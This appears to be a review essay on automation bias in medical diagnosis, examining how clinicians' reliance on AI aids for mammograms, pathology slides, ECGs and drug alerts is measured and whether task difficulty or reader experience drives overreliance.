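# Which diagnostic tasks make clinicians most reliant on machine output

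## How diagnostic aids work and how reliance on them is measured

Diagnostic AI aids are computer programs that give a clinician an output about a case while the clinician is still working out the diagnosis. One draws a box around a spot on a mammogram, another prints "atrial fibrillation" above a heart tracing, and a third estimates what share of the cells on a tissue slide belong to a tumour. The term covers both the rule-based software of the 1980s and 1990s and current machine-learning models. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observed in their systematic review, *Automation bias*, that most research finds better overall performance with such software but often overlooks the new errors the software introduces.

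Some of those errors arise because clinicians accept wrong output. A separate worry is that clinicians get worse at the task without an aid after using one for long enough. Discussions of both problems often focus on image reading, and researchers disagree about why. The cause may be the task, the reader's experience or the form of the tool's output. Another view is that most of the reliance is useful. Judging between these explanations requires some understanding of how clinicians read images and exactly what the studies count.

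### From image to diagnosis

A reader has to search the image, recognise that something in it stands out, and decide what it is. Researchers learned to tell these steps apart by tracking eye movements. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, give the example of a suspicious finding in a breast image that the reader fails to report. If the reader's eyes never land on the finding, the miss is a search error. If the eyes land on it briefly and move on, it is a recognition error. If they linger on it or keep coming back, it is a decision error.

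Kundel, Nodine and Carmody applied this scheme to clinicians looking for lung nodules on chest X-rays, and attributed about 30% of the misses to search, 25% to recognition and 45% to decision. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, a gaze that rested near the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds counted as a recognition error and a longer one as a decision error. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* objects that different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise, which makes the rule crude.

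The proportions also change with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in a virtual fly-through of the colon, search errors almost disappeared and most misses were recognition failures. "Image reading" therefore covers tasks that go wrong at different steps, and an aid that helps with one may do little for another.

### Where the aid comes in

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, sorted 104 image-reading products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023 by function. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspicious places on an image or video for the reader to judge. Diagnosis software gives a score or a category, such as a suspicion rating from 1 to 10, and some products combine scores with marks. Triage software flags whole examinations before anyone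 has read them, so that a clinician reads them sooner, and puts no marks on the image. Triage products made up 59% of the products and pure detection products 19%. Outside imaging, the software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) names a diagnosis outright.

A mark should help most with search errors, because it draws the radiologist's attention to a place they would have missed. It may also help when they passed over a spot too quickly. But if they have already studied a nodule and taken it for a blood vessel, the mark adds little except that the aid's output conflicts with their reading, and they have to decide whether to believe it. A score or a named diagnosis bears almost entirely on that decision.

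Triage software only reorders the queue, so its output should not affect any of the steps. But a reader who knows that the software did not flag a case may expect it to be normal. McNamara and colleagues mention a letter in which the FDA reminded providers that triage software for blocked large arteries in the brain is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

*The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* recounts that, for early detection software, the FDA required users to interpret the images before seeing the software's marks. This order makes users search unaided first. If their initial opinion is recorded, researchers can also compare it with the final one. Software that marks live colonoscopy video from the start allows neither the unaided search nor the comparison.

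### Automation bias, and what it is not

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself, so that the machine's errors become the user's. It can cause omission errors, in which the user misses something because the aid did not flag it. For example, an aid marks a harmless lymph node on the right side of a mammogram but misses a small cancer in the left breast. The radiologist examines the node, dismisses it and signs the case off as normal. Automation bias can also cause commission errors, in which the user acts on a wrong output. For example, an aid rates a patch of overlapping tissue on a normal mammogram as highly suspicious. The radiologist would have called it normal on her own, but she accepts the rating and recalls the woman for more tests. Omission errors lower a reader's sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that she catches), and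 commission errors lower her specificity (the share of healthy cases that she clears).

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, report secondhand a claim that automation bias is strongest when the machine calls a case normal, which would make omission errors the larger concern. They also describe a related idea, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are near the end of their shift.

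A radiologist and a good program will agree on most cases because both are right, and on a few because a misleading shadow leads both to the same wrong answer, so agreement with an aid is not evidence of automation bias. The aid has misled her only if she would have got the case right without it. Rejecting or ignoring correct output is also an error, called underreliance, and counting only how often people follow bad advice does not measure it.

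Deskilling is a lasting fall in unaided performance (how well a clinician does the task with the aid switched off) that comes from using the aid. It is different from being misled by the aid, since a reader could regularly follow wrong advice without losing skill, or resist all wrong advice and still get worse at searching because the software has been doing that part for her. To test for deskilling, researchers need unaided readings from before and after a period of use, so an experiment in which readers spend one afternoon with an aid cannot show it. In colonoscopy, the usual measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth.

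### The measures

The simplest way to measure reliance is to compare clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong. The system was a simulation, though, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the figures measure how readers respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

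A gap of this kind also doesn't show how the same people would have done on the same cases without advice. An ECG experiment by Hillson shows how much that can matter. It is reported in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), the doctoral thesis that sets out the systematic review at length. When an ECG came with an erroneous computer report, readers made the corresponding error on 55 of 63 occasions (87%). A comparison group who read the same tracings without the report made the error on 40 of 57 occasions (70%), so most of the error occurred even without the report.

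A stricter measure counts what are known as negative consultations, cases that a clinician first judged correctly but then changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Goddard regards them as the clearest measure of automation bias because they exclude cases where the clinician was already wrong before seeing the advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this count in pathology in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on screen. An estimate counted as correct if it and the true value were on the same side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), participants overturned their own correct judgement, and in another 29 they corrected a wrong one.

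The 7% understates how often pathologists are misled when the aid is wrong, because the 560 estimates include those where the aid was right and could not have misled anyone. Some of the 38 changes between the two rounds may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people seldom give the same number when they estimate the same slide twice, and no group repeated the task unaided. The count also doesn't measure the size of an error. By the 25% rule the aid did slightly more harm than good, yet when there was no time limit, the average distance from the true value fell with the aid from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

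For numerical estimates researchers often use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the aid's estimate is 60%, and the pathologist's final answer is 50%. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist had kept the 40% estimate and 1 if the pathologist had switched to the aid's 60%.

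The formula does not include the true percentage of tumour cells, so the weight is 0.5 whether or not the advice was good. If the slide really contains 60%, this pathologist has made too little use of good advice, and if it contains 40%, the aid has led the pathologist away from a correct answer. The count of overturned judgements would miss both cases, because 40, 50 and 60 all lie above the 25% line.

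The formula also fails when the first estimate and the advice coincide. The denominator is then zero and the weight undefined, so the cases in which reader and aid agreed from the start drop out. Other values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Had the pathologist gone down to 20%, away from the advice, the weight would be −1; a final answer of 80% would give 2. Researchers often trim such values back into range. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a normalised version:

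|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This score always lies between 0 and 1 when it is defined, but it doesn't show whether the clinician moved towards or away from the advice. The pathologist who went from 40% to 20% scores 0.33, the same as someone who moved a third of the way towards the advice.

Rosbach and colleagues found a mean of 0.51 on this normalised measure and compared it with the roughly 30% that people typically move towards outside advice. The comparison probably overstates reliance on the aid, since any change over the two weeks raises the score, whatever caused it. Their regression, which unlike the normalised measure accounts for the direction of change, gave the aid's figure a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own first estimate a weight of 0.55. They caution that such weights are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser have the same information,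 as when both work from the same slide.

None of these measures records whether anybody checked the output. A clinician who accepts every output without reading it will score well as long as the aid is right. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) therefore studied the checking itself in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, and found that prescribing errors increased when clinicians verified alerts less. Verification complexity is the mental work needed to check whether an output is right. It may differ between a drug alert, which a prescriber can look up in a reference book, and a faint shadow on a scan.

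### The Goddard review and the 26% figure

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review appeared online in June 2011 and in print in 2012, and later papers still compare their results with it. The review narrowed 13,821 papers to 74 studies, many of them from aviation, where researchers first described automation bias. Four of the studies reported overturned correct judgements, at rates between 6% and 11% of cases. Friedman's study found them in 6% of cases, while the correct diagnosis appeared only after the consultation in 12%, so the system did more good than harm. Berner counted 21 in 272 cases, about 8%. Westbrook reported 7%, while the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%. McKibbon's 11% came from physicians who looked up clinical questions in electronic resources of their own choosing, which is quite different from using a program that reads a scan.

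All four systems gave advice as text, so the 6–11% range is not direct evidence about images. Rosbach and colleagues nevertheless treat their own 7% as a sign that the bias is much the same across clinical settings. The denominators and tasks differ so much that the match could easily be a coincidence.

The imaging studies in the review mostly reported sensitivity and specificity, and their results conflict. In four of them, both measures fell when the detection software was inaccurate. In four others, sensitivity rose while specificity fell. Some found no automation bias, and one of these gave the plausible explanation that human readers could easily dismiss the software's false marks because the marks fell on places they did not find suspicious.

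Rosbach and colleagues write that erroneous advice raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%, and they credit the figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera. It actually comes from Goddard's 2012 thesis, which pooled three ECG studies and one study of medication orders to get a relative risk of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The 26% is a relative increase. In the combined totals from the four studies, participants were wrong on 54% of occasions with the erroneous aid and 42% without it, an absolute difference of about 12 percentage points. None of the studies involved a radiological image, a tissue slide or endoscopy video.

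The review also lists factors that seem to affect automation bias. Inexperience with the task tends to increase it, though inexperienced users also gained the most from the aids. Users rely more on a system when they trust it and less when they are confident in their own judgement. In one study, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was displayed prominently. In another, showing the system's confidence beside each piece of advice helped people rely on the advice more appropriately. Studies of training and of holding users accountable had mixed results.

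The review's list includes features of the task itself. Complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure could all make people rely more on the machine by using up the attention they need to check it. The evidence was thin and mixed. In one study, by Xu, people performed better on the harder trials, apparently because the difficulty made them inspect the data more closely.

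## The view that hard-to-check tasks create reliance

Task complexity is one of many entries in Goddard and colleagues' list. Other researchers give the task a much larger role. They argue that people accept a machine's output when checking it takes too much mental work, so reliance depends mainly on how hard the output is to check. If they are right, image reading should encourage reliance regardless of who does it or which product they use.

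### From competing tasks to single tasks

Most of the older research on automation comes from aviation and process control, where operators do several things at once. A pilot steering by hand while an automated system monitors the engine may not notice when that system misses a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

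A radiologist reading a mammogram with a computer aid has only one task and, apart from phone calls, can give it her full attention. If overreliance required competing tasks, she should be fairly safe from it.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared this older view with the published experiments. They found 890 papers and included 40, 6 of them from health care. Automation bias also occurred in single tasks. These were typically diagnostic tasks, where the user works out what is wrong, rather than monitoring tasks, where the user watches for a change. They also had high verification complexity, meaning that the machine's output was hard to check.

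Lyell and Coiera reached that last finding by rating each task by the mental work a user would need to establish whether the automation was right. Earlier researchers had looked at the demands of the task as a whole, or at the share of users who got the answer right, and the field had no agreed scale for either. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that illustrates the difference between an easy check and a hard one. In the simpler condition, people monitored gauges with the danger zones marked on them, so they could see at a glance whether a reading was out of range. In the harder condition, they saw raw numbers for four types of parameter and had to compare each number with a critical value they had memorized. They performed worse with the numbers.

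Verification complexity can also explain the older findings, because the work of checking seems to add up across simultaneous tasks. A pilot with several easy checks may face as much work as a radiologist with one hard check. Multitasking would then be one way that checking becomes too much work.

The two reviews disagree less than Lyell and Coiera suggest by calling their result contrary to the prevailing view. Parasuraman and Manzey made competing tasks a condition for complacency but not for automation bias. They also held that both depend on the person, the automation and the situation, so they would not accept that the task alone determines either.

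The evidence in the 2017 review is also thin. Few of the studies reported whether the errors were significantly more common than in a control condition. The result is an association across experiments that differed in many ways besides the difficulty of checking. Diagnosis and high verification complexity also tended to occur together, so the review can't show which of them mattered. A review can rate a task only from its published description, which is a weaker measure than timing people as they check.

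### Why images are hard to check

The first difficulty is the lack of anything to check the output against. A prescriber can look up a drug alert, but a radiologist who sees the aid's mark on a mammogram has nothing similar to consult. Earlier images sometimes help, and a biopsy could settle the question, but it comes after the decision the aid is supposed to inform. While reading the mammogram, the radiologist has to judge whether the aid is right mainly from the same image it has just processed.

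Counting the cells on a slide would be a better way to measure the share that are tumour cells, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that it takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye. This is difficult because cells differ in size, and a few large tumour cells can fill more of the image than many small inflammatory ones. A pathologist who checks the aid's figure by eye is therefore comparing it with another rough estimate.

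Faint signals add to the problem because a second look may not resolve them. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody found decision errors among missed lung nodules. Such errors happen after a long look, so looking again at the same shadow could easily produce the same answer. A reader who knows this has little reason to check again, and little ground for overruling a program she believes is accurate. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is particularly pronounced in ambiguous cases and when disease is rare.

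When a disease is rare, most checks of a machine's output turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose that 6 of 1,000 women who come for screening have breast cancer. An aid marks one place on each of 100 mammograms, including 5 of the 6 with cancer, and leaves the other 900 unmarked. The radiologist can find 5 cancers by checking the 100 marked places, but she has to search 900 complete mammograms to find the sixth. If she skips those searches, she will be right 899 times, and she may not hear about the one mistake until the cancer has grown.

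This example also contains the argument's most important step, which is that a clear result is much harder to check than a mark. A radiologist can check a mark by looking at one place, but checking a "nothing found" result means searching the whole image again, which is the work the aid was supposed to make easier. If the argument is right, missing marks should cause more trouble than false ones. That fits the claim, which Challen and colleagues report secondhand, that automation bias is strongest when the machine labels a case normal.

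Advice may also change how clinicians approach a diagnosis. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes an X-ray experiment in which physicians given an AI system's diagnosis tested whether it was correct instead of looking for their own evidence. Lyell told the magazine that this change was a form of automation bias. A physician who only tests the advice may reject a false diagnosis but is unlikely to find an abnormality that the system didn't flag.

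The difference between the two checks mostly disappears when the radiologist searches the image before turning on the aid, because she has already done the search needed to check a clear result. The argument is therefore strongest for aids that show their output from the start, as in live colonoscopy. It also assumes that readers cut their search short when an aid is present, which gaze recordings in mammography can test more directly than error counts.

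### An experiment with drug alerts

Prescribing makes a useful comparison because the prescriber can look up the answer. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated electronic system. Each patient's list included one drug the patient should not have had. In three scenarios, the system gave a correct alert for that drug. In another three, it gave no alert for that drug and a false alert for a safe one. In the remaining three, the alerts were off, and the students knew it.

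The students could consult a standard drug reference from within the system. The researchers told them that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and to always double-check. In fact, the system was wrong in half the scenarios where it was switched on.

The researchers varied complexity by changing the amount of information. Short scenarios had 6 pieces of information, including 3 drugs and details such as symptoms, allergies and test results. Long scenarios had 17 pieces, including 8 drugs, any of which might make one of the drugs unsafe. In a third set, also short, a dose calculation interrupted the students while they were reading about a drug.

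Students made an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous drug, and a commission error if they left out the safe drug that had triggered the false alert. The table gives the share of students who made each error.

| Scenario | Omission, alerts off | Omission, wrong alerts | Commission, alerts off | Commission, wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Short, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
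| Long | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts cut omission errors from 49% to 8% overall. Incorrect alerts raised omission errors by 29 percentage points and commission errors by 57. Both increases were significant in every kind of scenario, so the experiment shows automation bias in a task that involves no images.

Complexity made no difference to reliance. When the alerts were wrong, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in the long scenarios than in the short ones, but neither difference was significant. Interruptions had no significant effect either, although students could see their half-finished orders on screen when they came back, which probably made it easier to resume.

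The figures also give little support to the prediction that missing alerts do more harm than false ones. Prescribing has the same imbalance as image reading, since checking an alert meant reading one entry in the reference, while checking that no alert was missing meant working through every drug on the list. When the alerts were wrong, students made more omission errors than commission errors (78% against 64%), but they also missed about half of the dangerous drugs with the alerts off. Compared with that baseline, false alerts raised errors more, by 57 percentage points against 29 for missing alerts. Commissions could have risen by 93 points, though, and omissions by only 51, so a fairer comparison is the share of the possible increase, which was about the same for false alerts (61%) and missing ones (56%).

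### How much the students checked

In their 2019 follow-up, Lyell and colleagues studied checking using the system's logs of when students opened the drug reference. Students opened it at least once in about 65% of the scenarios. In those scenarios, they spent 34% of their time reading it when the alerts were off, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were correct. Every student worked under all three conditions in random order, so the alerts very probably caused the drop in reading.

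The link between less reading and more errors is less certain because the students chose how much to read, and careful students may both read more and make fewer mistakes. The differences were also small. Students who missed the dangerous drug had spent 25% of their time in the reference, compared with 28% for those who caught it.

Students often made errors even after opening the right entry. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of students missed the dangerous drug despite having opened the entry that would have revealed the danger, compared with 35% when the alerts were off. Of those who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 46% still left out the safe drug. Lyell and colleagues compare this with "looking but not seeing", an effect known from aviation and process control, in which people have the necessary information in front of them but do not take it in.

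Longer scenarios reduced checking but did not increase errors. Students spent 34% of their time in the reference in the short scenarios and 20% in the long ones. The median times were 2 minutes 45 seconds and 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students spent very roughly 55 seconds reading about 3 drugs in the short scenarios and 63 seconds reading about 8 in the long ones, which is less than half as much time per drug. These figures are approximate because the medians include scenarios in which nobody opened the reference. Lyell and colleagues find it puzzling that errors did not rise, and suggest that both kinds of scenario may already have been complex enough to produce automation bias.

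An earlier analysis of the same experiment examined whether high cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes, caused the errors. Students who missed dangerous drugs had a lower load than those who caught them. This seems to conflict with Lyell and Coiera's conclusion that automation bias goes with the load people experience. The two findings can be reconciled if the prospect of a laborious check discourages people from attempting it, since someone who gives up early will also show a low load. But the students may have seen no need for effort because they trusted the alerts, in which case the difficulty of checking had little to do with their errors.

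### Is a longer task harder to check?

Defenders of the view can reply that the experiment made the task longer without making each check harder. Adding five drugs gives the student more checks to do, but each one still involves opening an entry, reading the warnings and comparing them with the patient's details. Adding drugs therefore doesn't reproduce the difficulty of image reading, where each check is hard in itself.

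This reply is fair for false alerts, which students could check with a single entry in both the short and long scenarios. The similar rates of commission errors therefore provide almost no evidence about verification complexity. The reply is weaker for missing alerts. To notice a missing alert in a long scenario, students had to consider 8 drugs instead of 3 and compare them with more facts about the patient. They found the long scenarios more demanding, yet omission errors did not increase. This null result is still weak evidence against the view, because students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs even in short scenarios with the alerts off. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in complexity may have been too small to show an effect.

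If one entry is enough to test a false alert, as the reply implies, then the check is easy and the view predicts that few students will be misled, but 64% were. Defenders of the view could answer that students can look up an entry without understanding it, and that the check was hard for these students, most of whom rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair. This may be true, but any task on which people follow wrong advice could then count as hard to check, which would make the view impossible to refute. To avoid this, researchers would have to rate the difficulty of the check before counting the errors.

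Two other experiments give mixed evidence. Bailey and Scerbo's comes closer to the test the view's defenders need, because replacing marked gauges with raw numbers makes each check harder without adding more checks. But raw numbers are also harder to monitor without any automation, so worse performance does not by itself show greater reliance. Goddard and colleagues had general practitioners choose drugs for written cases. According to Lyell and colleagues, the difficult cases lowered the doctors' unaided accuracy but did not affect how often they followed wrong advice. As in the student experiment, though, advice on a difficult case is not necessarily hard to check.

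The prescribing results show that people sometimes rely heavily on a machine even when they have a practical way to check it. The results are still consistent with a weaker version of the view, that people rely on a machine more when its output is harder to check.

### Less time to check

Researchers can also test the view by keeping the task the same and giving participants less time to check. Rosbach and colleagues did this in their pathology experiment by putting a 10-second countdown on half of the images, both when participants estimated alone and when they had the aid.

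The aid was a working program, so its errors were real. Its developers had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, and the experiment also included images from two other collections, one of which was of bowel cancer. The program detected cells very accurately on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The screen showed which cells it had detected, so the pathologists could inspect those as well as the percentage, although 10 seconds left little time to do so.

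Participants overturned 19 correct judgements in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it, about 7% in both cases. If the effort of checking decides how much people rely on an aid, the countdown should have increased that number. But with so few cases, the experiment could have missed a real change. Even if the estimates were independent, which they were not, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points either way, so the true rate with the countdown could plausibly have been as high as 11%.

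When participants overturned a correct judgement, the errors in their final estimates did look larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from 19 widely varying estimates, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that participants relied more on the aid is stronger. Their mean score on the normalised measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Hurried and erratic estimates could also have raised that score, but the regression, which takes direction into account, also showed greater reliance. Under pressure, the weight of the aid's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the pathologist's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

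Most of this extra reliance seems to have done no harm on average. The countdown increased participants' mean error by 1.7 percentage points when they worked alone and by only 0.5 when they had the aid. Rosbach and colleagues warn that a countdown on each image poorly imitates a pathologist's working day, where the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting. Outside medicine, some experiments have found that people rely more on automation when time is short, while others have found that they rely on it less.

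These results fit the idea that people rely more on an aid when checking is harder, though the shift was modest and did not measurably increase the number of correct judgements the pathologists abandoned. Reliance also varied among pathologists viewing the same images. It fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up through four bands of professional experience, which puts those with more than 15 years about 0.18 below those with less than 5. Task difficulty cannot explain this difference, since everyone did the same task, but its size is uncertain because only two participants were in the lowest band.

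## The view that the reader's experience decides

The difference between junior and senior pathologists suggests that overreliance may stem from the reader. If so, a wrong output mainly misleads people who lack the knowledge to reject it, and an image that is safe for one reader can be risky for another.

The clearest example is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in brain scans from 20 cases, once with an AI aid's marks and once without. Some marks were false, including one on a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off and one on an artery that divides and rejoins, both harmless variants. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the aid, but in only 7 with it. The number of such ratings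 fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

Each group gave only thirty ratings, probably from three readers with ten cases each, so a single easily swayed novice could account for most of the drop. But the pattern is what the view predicts, and the three groups had done equally well on these cases without the aid.

### Why experience should protect

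A reader who has seen hundreds of funnel-shaped widenings can recognise one under the machine's mark and move on. A novice can see that something is there but has little besides the mark to suggest what it is.

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton developed this idea in their 1998 theory of technology dominance, which they proposed for accountants who used expert systems. "Dominance" meant that the software, rather than the user, ends up controlling the decision. They named four influences on reliance: the user's experience with the task, how complex the user finds the task, how familiar the user is with the aid, and how well the aid's approach fits the user's own. They predicted that people with little experience rely on the aid because they have no settled approach, while experienced people rely on it mainly when they find the task complex and the aid is familiar and suits the way they work.

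The theory predicts the most harm when the aid is much more expert than its user, because the user then can't tell good output from bad. The users who could benefit most from a powerful aid would therefore also be the most at risk from it. The theory lists task complexity as a cause too, alongside experience.

A second explanation is that reliance depends on how clinicians' trust in the machine compares with their confidence in themselves. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to take over when they trusted it less. By the same reasoning, a radiologist and a junior doctor could trust an aid equally, but the radiologist might rely on it less because she has more confidence in her own reading.

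Confidence helps a reader avoid overreliance only if she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. A radiologist who is always confident will reject the aid's correct outputs along with its mistakes, and so will rely on it too little instead of too much. An experienced reader therefore needs to know which outputs to reject, and general confidence does not help her judge that.

### Mammograms with right and wrong suggestions

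The best-known evidence on experience comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with simulated AI advice. They used BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The first 10 of the 50 AI suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The 11 radiologists in the least experienced group had been reading mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

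The table shows the mean share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Radiologists at all experience levels were almost equally accurate when the machine's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Moderate experience made little difference to accuracy.

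The gap in the last column combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice, and the two could vary differently across groups. The harm to each group cannot be measured separately because the radiologists never rated the mammograms unaided.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of the mammograms correctly on their own, and the very experienced ones 75%. Correct suggestions would then have raised the first group's accuracy by 30 points and the second group's by 7, while wrong suggestions would have lowered it by 30 points in both groups. This would produce exactly the gaps in the table, even though experience gave no protection against wrong advice. With other starting points, the same gaps could mean that experience protects a great deal, so the published percentages aren't enough to tell which is true.

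Novices plausibly received more help, because correct output tends to bring readers of different experience closer together. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* measured how well readers' ratings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Juniors scored 0.506 and seniors 0.538 without AI, and both groups scored 0.611 with it. If Dratsch's novices would also have done worse without AI, they must have gained more from correct suggestions to reach the same 80%.

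Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far readers followed suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. The mean score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. These scores are better evidence for the view because they take account of the direction of the error. But they still lack an unaided baseline, and inexperienced radiologists may rate mammograms too high even without the machine's suggestions.

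*Augmentation or erosion?* says the experiment has strong internal validity because the same radiologists saw both right and wrong suggestions. That design provides good evidence that the suggestions affected the ratings at every level of experience.

### Heart tracings read inside and outside cardiology

In an ECG experiment reported in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues recruited 30 junior doctors at a Czech university hospital, 15 training in cardiology and 15 in other branches of internal medicine. Each doctor interpreted the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals. The tracings had no diagnosis in one round and a single proposed diagnosis in another, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong for half of the tracings. Half of the doctors did these two rounds in the opposite order, so that practice would not favour either. In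 the final round, each tracing had four proposed diagnoses, one of them correct.

Doctors outside cardiology accepted 42.3% of the wrong single diagnoses, and cardiology trainees accepted 30.7%. The difference is in the direction the view predicts, but with 15 doctors in each group it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, analysed what appear to be the same 9,000 interpretations and stated more firmly that automation bias has a greater effect on less expert physicians. They reported that wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy by 59% among doctors outside cardiology and by 43% among cardiology trainees.

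The cardiology trainees accepted 89.6% of the machine's correct diagnoses, and the group outside cardiology accepted 87.5%. The cardiology trainees seem to have been better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones. If they had simply been more confident and more willing to overrule the machine, they should have rejected more of its correct diagnoses too. Some of the agreement was not reliance, since the cardiology trainees would have reached more of the correct diagnoses by themselves than the other group would have.

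The confidence ratings also count against the idea that reliance depends simply on the balance between trust in the machine and self-confidence. Cardiology trainees were more confident than the other doctors both when they were right and when they were dangerously wrong. Across the experiment, confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of the interpretation (0.12 to 0.23), so a doctor who deferred to the machine whenever she felt unsure would often have deferred on the wrong tracings. Wrong diagnoses from the machine also made doctors in both groups slightly less confident in their correct answers, weakening the confidence that is supposed to protect them from bad advice.

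The doctors also read the tracings unaided, so the experiment gives some idea of how much right advice helped and how much wrong advice harmed. In Novotny and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct interpretation were 1.4 times as high with no diagnosis as with a wrong one, and 10.9 times as high with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one. If a doctor interprets 40% of tracings correctly when the diagnosis is wrong, these ratios correspond to about 48% with no diagnosis and 88% with a right one, so most of the difference between right and wrong advice would come from right advice helping.

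The model may underestimate the harm, because it adjusts for the doctors' confidence, which the wrong diagnoses had already reduced. Even so, the 43% and 59% drops that Bond and colleagues reported seem too large to be drops from unaided accuracy. They probably compare accuracy after right advice with accuracy after wrong advice, as the mammography figures do.

The experiment also compares specialties more than levels of experience. Both groups were early in their training, averaging 36 months' experience for those in cardiology and 28 for those outside it. Each extra month raised the odds of a correct answer by about 1%, while working outside cardiology lowered them by 26%. This suggests that practice with the task matters more than time spent as a doctor.

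### Chest X-rays and physicians who are not radiologists

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system.

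Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points more accurate. By that measure, specialist training did not protect against wrong advice.

Other results from the experiment show why the gap is misleading. Among radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times and 28% always gave a wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. Among the other physicians, the shares were 17% and 42%. These figures imply that radiologists diagnosed about 50% of the wrongly advised X-rays correctly, compared with about 38% for the others. Adding each group's gap to these figures gives an accuracy with right advice of roughly 90% for radiologists and 75% for the others. The radiologists did better under both kinds of advice, so subtracting one accuracy from the other cancelled out their advantage.

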